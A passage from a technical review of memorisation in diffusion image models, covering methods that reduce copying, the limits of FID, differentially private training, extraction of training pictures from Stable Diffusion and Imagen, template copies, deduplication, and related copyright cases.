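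They did compare it with two methods that never use complete, clean pictures. One hides parts of each picture, and the other adds noise to all of them. The results for 300 faces were as follows.

| Training pictures used | Near-exact copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.9% | 16.2 |
| Partly hidden | 30.3% | 23.4 |
| Noised | 10.6% | 27.9 |
| Clean below σ_n, noised above | 29.9% | 15.1 |

Training only on noised images prevented the most copying but made the generated images much worse. This fits the prediction that clean images matter at low noise. However, a network also needs clean images to learn edges and textures that many photographs share, so the loss of quality does not show that it needs to memorise any particular photograph.

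Other methods have also reduced copying without raising FID. Leaving intermediate noise levels out of training, as in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, nearly eliminated copies of 2,000 car pictures and improved FID. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) masks out most of the training loss. With 98% masked, FID on 10,000 celebrity faces fell from 13.7 to 5.1, and the generated pictures moved further from the training set. The change in FID again depended on the amount of data. FID fell from 26.0 to 15.6 with 100,000 ImageNet pictures, but only from 4.98 to 4.83 with all of ImageNet. *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (2026) changes the noising process and reports fewer copies at similar FID for four sizes of training set. None of these results guarantees that a particular picture will not be copied, and Shah and colleagues say that their method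 offers no privacy guarantee.

### Changing a network after training

In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Ye and colleagues tried to reduce copying by making a trained network smaller. They trained a transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed the 20% of its attention heads (components that relate different parts of the image) that contributed least at low noise. They then briefly trained the remaining network.

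| Network | Copies | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 15.5 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Least important heads removed | 68.6% | 15.1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Random heads removed | 66.9% | 17.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones. Removing random heads reduced copying slightly more, so choosing the heads carefully mainly protected quality. Precision fell, though Ye and colleagues point out that copies inflate it. Their theorems are about how large a network must be and guarantee nothing about the pruned network. The theorem on training loss also assumes that all groups are equally common, so it does not address the harm of losing rare groups.

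In their experiments on eight Gaussian clusters, they avoided FID because they knew the true distribution and could measure how probable new data were under the model. With 3,200 training points, weight decay, which discourages large weights, reduced copying and improved the model's fit to new data. With 10,000 points, there was little copying to prevent, and strong weight decay made the fit worse.

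In *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) instead make random changes to the weights of a trained network. The simple version moves the weights in a straight line, and moves them further in directions where the loss is flat. The Riemannian version follows a curve along the loss surface, which steers it away from regions of high loss. They tested both on a model that had memorised two numbers, −1.5 and 1.5. The true distribution was a pair of bell curves centred on those numbers. The straight-line version reduced copying more than the Riemannian version but matched the true distribution less well.

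Their theory shows that a small change can move an output across the threshold for counting as a copy, and that the Riemannian weights end no further from the original than the straight-line ones. Neither result guarantees that the model will produce no copies. Their CIFAR-10 experiment changed only the first layer of a network trained on 1,000 pictures, and they report no copying rate or FID for it. Changes in the steepest direction led several starting points to the same picture of a deer. They also acknowledge that their generated images closely resemble training images with unstructured noise added, so the images could pass a distance test without being new in any useful sense.

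### Prompts that trigger copies

Shah and colleagues' method barely helps when a text prompt triggers the copying. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 10,000 captioned pictures and measured how similar each generated picture was to its nearest training picture. Their method reduced the average similarity from 0.378 to 0.373, while FID changed from 18.2 to 18.3. This time, a large reduction in copying came with a worse FID. An existing method that weakens the effect of memorised prompts reduced the similarity to 0.208 but raised FID to 21.4, and combining the two methods gave a similarity of 0.192 and an FID of 20.7.

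In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) change how a released model uses the prompt, without retraining it. For each part of the picture, the model gives the words of the prompt different weights. During the first few sampling steps, they spread these weights over neighbouring words so that no single word dominates. Throughout sampling, they also double the weight of the prompt's words and reduce the weight of the filler positions after them to a tenth.

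In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts known to produce copies, average similarity to the training images fell from 0.547 to 0.209. A standard measure of how well images match their prompts also fell, from 0.303 to 0.269, and a score trained to predict human preferences fell from 0.06 to −0.26. In another model, DeepFloyd IF, matches to known training templates fell from 38.9% to 20.1%, and both quality scores also fell.

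Part of this loss may not reflect worse images, because a copied training picture tends to match its caption and so can raise the original model's prompt score. The preference score suggests that the change also makes the images worse. Joo and colleagues could limit this harm by applying the method only when a detector flagged a prompt. Similarity then fell less, to 0.348, but the average preference score on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Their mathematical result gives conditions under which a single attention step keeps the information that neighbouring words share while putting less weight on the original words. It does not guarantee that the finished picture is new.

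FID would be a poor way to judge these methods. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) compares several ways of preventing copying in Stable Diffusion and reports that two of them had better FID scores than its own method even though their images matched the prompts poorly.

### What an equal FID can conceal

Shah and colleagues' theorem concerns rare groups, which barely affect FID. FID compares only the mean and covariance of image features. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and therefore an FID of zero. Chen also adjusted 512 images of random noise until their features had nearly the right mean and covariance. The images were still unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of 512 real pictures.

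A rough calculation, not taken from the literature, shows how little FID can change when a model omits rare groups of pictures. Suppose that 90% of pictures form one round cloud in feature space with a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% belong to 1,000 equally rare groups of the same shape, each centred 10 standard deviations away in a direction of its own. A model that reproduces the common pictures perfectly but never generates any of the rare groups has an FID of only about 0.026. Shifting all the pictures by 0.16 standard deviations in a single direction would have about the same effect on FID. FID comparisons between prevention methods are far too coarse to reveal such a loss.

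Coverage, the share of real pictures with a generated picture nearby, is more informative. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) measured it separately from fidelity for a diffusion model of brain scans. The generated scans were close to the real ones by their fidelity measure, but covered only 38% of the real set. They also found that the kind of recall Ye and colleagues used rose when they removed whole types of image from a generated set. This recall measure sets the threshold for closeness by the spacing between generated pictures, which grows when pictures are missing. The rise in recall after pruning is therefore weak evidence of greater variety.

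Equal FID thus shows that a network can copy less without harming the overall statistics of its output. It is still unknown whether the network represents groups with only one training picture. Shah and colleagues' method is also a limited test of their theory, because it keeps the clean pictures at low noise, where fitting them matters according to the theory.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only approach discussed here that limits copying by a mathematical guarantee. For any two training sets X and X′ that differ in one picture, and any set of possible outcomes S, a training algorithm M must satisfy

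Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance, often around one in a million. Let S be the event that a model produces a close match to a particular picture. With ε = 1, training on that picture can multiply the chance of a match by at most 2.7, apart from δ. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the formula places no limit on any event that would happen more than once in 22,000 attempts without the picture. The guarantee holds for every picture, however rare, and against every attack on the model.

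The usual method of private training caps how much each picture can change the network in one step and adds random noise to the combined change. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) measured how this affects image quality. They took diffusion models already trained on computer-rendered faces and trained part of each network on one of two collections of real photographs, with and without privacy. FID (higher is worse) rose sharply as the privacy guarantee became stronger.

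| Real photographs | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.1 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
| FairFace | 12.2 | 31.2 | 62.4 |

*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) compares a newer private method with and without privacy noise on four datasets. At ε = 10, the noise raised FID roughly two- to threefold, for example from 5.7 to 11.6. But classifiers trained on the generated images lost at most 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, so the images kept most of the information those classifiers needed. The damage can be greater when training data are scarce. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026), a diffusion model's FID on handwritten digits rose from 66.9 to 182.8 as the privacy noise increased.

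Much of the recent progress comes from public data. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, took models already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on private pictures. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, list this method's FID on CIFAR-10 as 9.8 at ε = 10. A later method scored 8.4, and an earlier one, which trained only on the private pictures, scored 97.7. The privacy guarantee does not cover the public pictures, which may include many examples of groups that are rare in the private set. A good score therefore does not show that a model could learn such groups without memorising anything.

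Cheng and colleagues do not train on the private pictures. For each new picture, they draw a small random batch of private ones and use a modified empirical optimum for the noisier steps, with a cap on each picture's influence. The noise that the sampler already adds provides the privacy, and a public network finishes the picture. If they used every private picture and continued to a noise level of 0.1, low enough for a recognisable result, a single output would have an ε of about 200. Stopping at a level of 5 would reduce ε to about 1, but the result would look like pure noise. With small batches and the public network, they reached an FID of 27.1 on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 11. The guarantee covers this sampler, not ordinary networks trained on private pictures.

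Feldman's theory predicts that private training reduces accuracy most for rare groups. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on privately generated data lost more accuracy, or lost it less predictably, on minority groups. Archbold and colleagues examined this for faces by training classifiers on the generated pictures and testing them on real photographs. On FairFace at ε = 10, rarer groups lost more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's frequency and its loss. On CelebA the correlation was only −0.08, and accuracy also fell a great deal for some common groups and features.

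At ε = 1 the correlation on FairFace disappeared too, but the classifiers were close to guessing for all groups, so their results could not differ much between groups. Archbold and colleagues suggest that small features such as glasses suffer because they occupy only a few pixels.

These results are the closest existing test of whether limiting memorisation harms rare groups, but they do not isolate that effect. Privacy noise also makes it harder to learn features that thousands of pictures share, and the groups studied are broad categories of age, race and appearance rather than groups with a single training picture.

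## What has been extracted from large image models

The experiments described so far mostly used small training sets, which researchers could search completely. Released text-to-image models learn from more than a hundred million captioned pictures, and researchers study their copying mainly by extraction, the deliberate recovery of training pictures. In this section, a model has memorised a training picture if it can produce a close match to it, even if it rarely does so in ordinary use. Large models have memorised some pictures, but nearly all the known copies are of pictures, or parts of pictures, that appear many times in the training data. The argument about singletons does not cover this repeated material.

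### The searches of 2023

The best-known search, by Nasr and colleagues, targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images. They expected duplicated images to be the easiest to recover, so they generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. Most captions produce a different image each time, so they compared a caption's outputs with the training data only if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. A strict pixel-distance test identified 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

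Somepalli and colleagues took a random sample of captions instead. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) report in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* that this search generated one picture for each of 9,000 captions and found 170 copies. That is 1.9% of the captions, compared with 0.03% for Nasr and colleagues, who had chosen the most repeated pictures. Much of the gap probably arises because Somepalli and colleagues also counted copied objects in the foreground or background of an otherwise new picture. They also drew their captions from the 12 million pictures used in the last rounds of training, where a typical sampled picture appeared about 11 times.

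Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, made the search take far less computation. Captions of memorised pictures often produce a sharp image after a single denoising step, whereas other captions produce a blur. Webster used this difference to select 30,000 captions from those of the 2 million most duplicated pictures, and found 153 copies in the first version of Stable Diffusion. Of these, 71 matched the caption's own picture, 37 matched another training picture, and 45 matched a training picture except in one region.

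Nasr and colleagues also looked for copies in models that take no prompts. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. Among these they found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would contain at least a dozen copies on average. Gu and colleagues found none in a sample of that size, but their model had twice as much training data and they used a different test.

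### Unusual pictures in Imagen

A smaller experiment by Nasr and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on singletons. They tried to extract unusual pictures instead of repeated ones, choosing the training pictures with the greatest average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbours in the training set, measured using CLIP features.

Nasr and colleagues tried to extract 500 training images from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. They tried 10,000 with Stable Diffusion and recovered none. At Imagen's success rate they would have recovered about 60, so chance does not explain the difference. They attribute it to Imagen's greater size (2 billion parameters), longer training and smaller training set. Controlled experiments also link these conditions to more copying.

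The three pictures show that a large model can copy an image that has no duplicates in its training data. Nasr and colleagues did not try the same attack on ordinary pictures that appeared once, so the result does not show that unusual pictures are especially likely to be copied. In a separate test, they recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in Imagen's training data, a rate of 2.3%, compared with 0.6% for the most unusual pictures.

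A picture that appears only once is also not necessarily a singleton. It may have a few close relatives in the training set even if its average distance to 1,000 neighbours is large. And an unusual picture probably has an unusual caption, which by itself makes copying easier. Connecting the result to the theory would require testing whether copying those three pictures made Imagen better at similar pictures it had never seen. Nobody knows whether Stable Diffusion, which copied none of its 10,000 pictures, does worse on rare subjects as a result.

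Unusual pictures stand out more clearly in a model's loss than in its output. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 more CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data and compared each picture's loss in models that had trained on it with its loss in models that had not. They used the difference to infer which pictures another model had trained on. They identified about 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. The easiest to identify all looked very different from the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest all had an identical duplicate in the dataset, so a model could have trained on the same image even when that entry was missing from its training set.

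Comparing a model's loss with and without a picture in its training data is close to the test of memorisation that the theory of Shah and colleagues lacks. The results suggest that training on a picture changes the loss most when the picture is unusual, although the pictures researchers extract are mostly repeated ones. The inference worked best at noising steps 50 to 300 out of 1,000 and was less accurate with less noise, which supports the earlier doubt about memorisation at very low noise.

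The inference also became more accurate during training, with the share of training pictures it identified rising from 7% to nearly 100% as FID fell. Nasr and colleagues suggest that Feldman's theory may extend to generative models, and ask whether diffusion models outperform older generators because they memorise more. But longer training can both improve FID and show the network each picture more often, so image quality and memorisation could increase together without memorisation causing the improvement.

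### Why repeated pictures are a different case

Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. They searched using only the captions of repeated pictures, which exaggerates this pattern. Even so, 100 copies are less than one millionth of the training set, so a small amount of repetition can be enough to make a picture extractable.

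The argument about singletons depends on not knowing whether another example will ever appear, but a picture that occurs 100 times will probably turn up again in data collected the same way. A model that matched the distribution of its training data exactly would have to generate this picture occasionally, as with the company logo discussed earlier. However, the repetition often reflects how many websites use a picture, and developers may not want their model to reproduce that frequency.

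Repetition alone does not make a model copy a picture. Nasr and colleagues recovered only 109 of their 350,000 highly duplicated pictures. Captions matter too. Webster found that exactly copied pictures were more likely than other highly duplicated ones to have the same caption each time they appeared. A caption that always accompanies one picture identifies it. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) report in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* that Somepalli and colleagues later found copying common in models that take text prompts and much less frequent in models that do not.

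### Copies of templates

Online shops often reuse one photograph for many products. Software pastes a new design onto a T-shirt or changes the colour of a carpet, and leaves the person wearing the shirt or the room around the carpet unchanged. Webster found that diffusion models reproduce the fixed part of such pictures while varying the rest, and called these outputs "template verbatims".

Yarkoni and colleagues searched for templates without using the training data. They combined 108 short product phrases from shopping websites with general descriptions such as "floral" and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified 67 templates, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one. Some templates contained the face or body of a real person who had modelled the product, although the prompt asked only for an item of clothing. To check their judgement, the researchers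 showed 70 volunteers the source pictures alongside generated ones, and the volunteers largely agreed with them.

Many of these copies do not match any single training picture. One generated person had a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. In other cases the room stayed the same but a different lamp stood in the same place. Several related phrases also led to the same group of templates. An existing method for detecting memorised prompts classified only 59.5% of the outputs correctly, and a method for preventing copying only reduced the number of phrases that produced a template from 28 to 22.

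Yarkoni and colleagues also made their own templates to test whether a shared layout would cause this kind of copying. They photographed a mug in three places, pasted simple patterns over it, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. The model reproduced the three scenes. When they used more realistic product pictures, it no longer reproduced any scene exactly but still produced blends and variations of them.

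Unlike a singleton, a template belongs to a large group of pictures that share most of their content, so a model that learns the group correctly will reproduce that content. Because the pictures are not exact duplicates, templates are hard to remove from a training set.

### What removing duplicates achieves

Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion captioned pictures. Webster reports that almost a third of these pictures were near-duplicates and that about 500 million were identical files. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicates before training. Webster also compared copying across several models.

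| Model | Duplicates removed | Exact copies | Copies of a picture with another caption | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, exact copies fell by 94% and template copies by about half. (Webster writes that the second version produced no exact copies, but the table lists four.) The bottom two rows come from much smaller searches. Webster tried only the 500 most promising prompts from Stable Diffusion 1 on DeepFloyd IF and about 100 on Midjourney, so the low numbers do not mean that those models copy less.

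Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, found a smaller drop with a different search. They looked for prompts to which a model reacted unusually strongly, generated pictures from them, and searched the web for matches. Counting pictures with the same layout as one, they found 151 memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1 and 55 in Stable Diffusion 2. For those in version 2, they often found more than 100 pictures on the web with the same layout but different colours. They suggest that these repeated layouts escaped the removal of duplicates. Webster likewise found that templates have few duplicates by the usual measures, but many when one ignores the part that varies.

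Removing duplicates may not have caused the fall in exact copies. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to a change in how the model reads prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns every prompt into 77 vectors. A marker at the end of the prompt produces a vector that summarises the whole text, and the software repeats this marker to fill any unused positions. A short prompt therefore gives the network dozens of near-copies of this summary vector. All the memorised prompts reported before this paper were short enough to leave more than 30 such copies.

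Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably reproduced a training picture. When they blanked out the filler positions, the output no longer resembled the original copy, and the average similarity was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When they blanked out the prompt's own words, the similarity was 0.42. Replacing the filler with an unrelated symbol lowered the similarity to 0.14 with little loss of image quality. Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer repeats the end marker as filler, and Kim and No argue that this accidental change explains why it makes almost no exact copies.

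Their experiments show that copying in version 1.4 depends on the filler, but not what would have happened if the developers had trained the model with different filler or without duplicates. The two versions differ in both respects and in the network that encodes the prompt. Separating the causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without each change.

### Newer models

Most extraction research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022. Kim and No chose it because researchers had not yet systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

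Yarkoni and colleagues tested three models from 2024 (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1) with the phrases that had worked on version 1.4. They obtained recognisable templates from all three, though less copying than from the older models. They give examples but no counts, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The test could also have missed templates that only the newer models had memorised, since all the phrases came from the search on version 1.4.

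In some cases Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a template but kept traces of it. For one beach towel, the pictures still showed a person in a pose that Yarkoni and colleagues recognised from the template in version 1.4. They conclude that a model may have memorised something even when reconstruction fails.

Newer models are harder to check because developers often keep their training data secret. Researchers then have to search the web for matches, as Hong and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion after its training data became unavailable. A close match is strong evidence of copying, but it does not prove that the model trained on that particular file.

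### What the counts can show

Every count of extracted images depends on how hard the researchers searched. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by applying two kinds of search to the same models. One generates pictures in the ordinary way and checks them for copies of training pictures. The other steers each picture during sampling towards outputs on which the model behaves as it does on its training data. The table gives the number of different training pictures each search recovered. For the ordinary search, it gives the result from the better of two samplers.

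| Training data | Generated pictures | Ordinary sampling | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 131,072 | 55 | 141 |
| CIFAR-100 | 131,072 | 129 | 358 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 131,072 | 41 | 163 |
| Animal faces (AFHQv2) | 131,072 | 27 | 123 |
| Human faces (FFHQ) | 131,072 | 4 | 23 |
| Web pictures (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 250,000 | 7 | 27 |

Steering recovered two and a half to six times as many training pictures as the ordinary search, from the same models and the same number of generated pictures. The ordinary search had therefore missed most of the recoverable pictures. Hong and colleagues likewise found 55 memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 2, whereas Webster's published prompts gave only 25 when counted the same way. The published totals are thus lower bounds on what these models have memorised.

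Nasr and colleagues could also have missed copies among the pictures they generated, because they required ten nearly identical outputs before treating a caption as suspicious. Yarkoni and colleagues found copies that appeared fewer than ten times, some only once.

Without using prompts or training data, Sharma and Martiniani recovered pictures that ordinary sampling rarely produces. They repeatedly added noise to a picture and removed it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, for up to 10,000 rounds. With little noise, the process ended in blank images or simple patterns. With more noise, it settled on logos and placeholder graphics from websites, and with still more, on product photographs and furnished rooms. Some pictures stayed almost unchanged for thousands of rounds, and a web search found close matches for them. The same procedure on a CIFAR-10 model recovered an image of a car that Nasr and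 colleagues had also extracted.

Sharma and Martiniani then used the method to compare prompts. The prompt for the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz led to the known training photograph, and in four of five runs the photograph remained for another 1,000 rounds after they removed the prompt. A prompt for the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road* produced pictures with the same idea but never the cover itself, and these disappeared within a few rounds after the prompt was removed. A model can therefore retain a particular photograph even without a prompt for it. Sharma and Martiniani give examples but no total. Many of the pictures they recovered from Stable Diffusion recur across the web, so the method has not yet shown that the model retains pictures that appeared only once in its training data.

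These counts do not measure how often models copy training images in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues generated more than a million pictures for each copy they reported, but that average is a poor guide to what a particular user will see. A user who types one of the memorised captions may get a copy within a few attempts, while most other users will never see one.

The closest evidence on ordinary use comes from prompts that people had typed. Yarkoni and colleagues found their product phrases in about 0.18% of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 0.05% of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. They tested 35 of the shortest matching prompts, and 15 produced a template. This small experiment shows that people can trigger copying by accident, but it does not give the overall rate, because short prompts contain little besides the product phrase and the researchers chose only prompts with phrases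 they knew could trigger copying.

### Privacy and copyright

Extraction raises questions of copyright as well as the privacy of the people pictured. Nasr and colleagues found that 35% of the pictures they extracted from Stable Diffusion had explicit notices restricting reuse. Whether the model is also a copy is a separate legal question. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court rejected the photo agency's claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the judge as writing that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". Extraction shows that a model's weights can hold enough information to reproduce some training pictures, but Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion stored copies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *Getty Images v Stability AI: Getty granted permission to appeal*. Getty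 argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The appeal concerns whether something must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, and Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Courts may also hold developers responsible for what their models produce, whatever the weights contain. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be responsible for copyright infringements in what its Gemini model writes. That opinion is not a ruling, and it concerns news articles rather than images.
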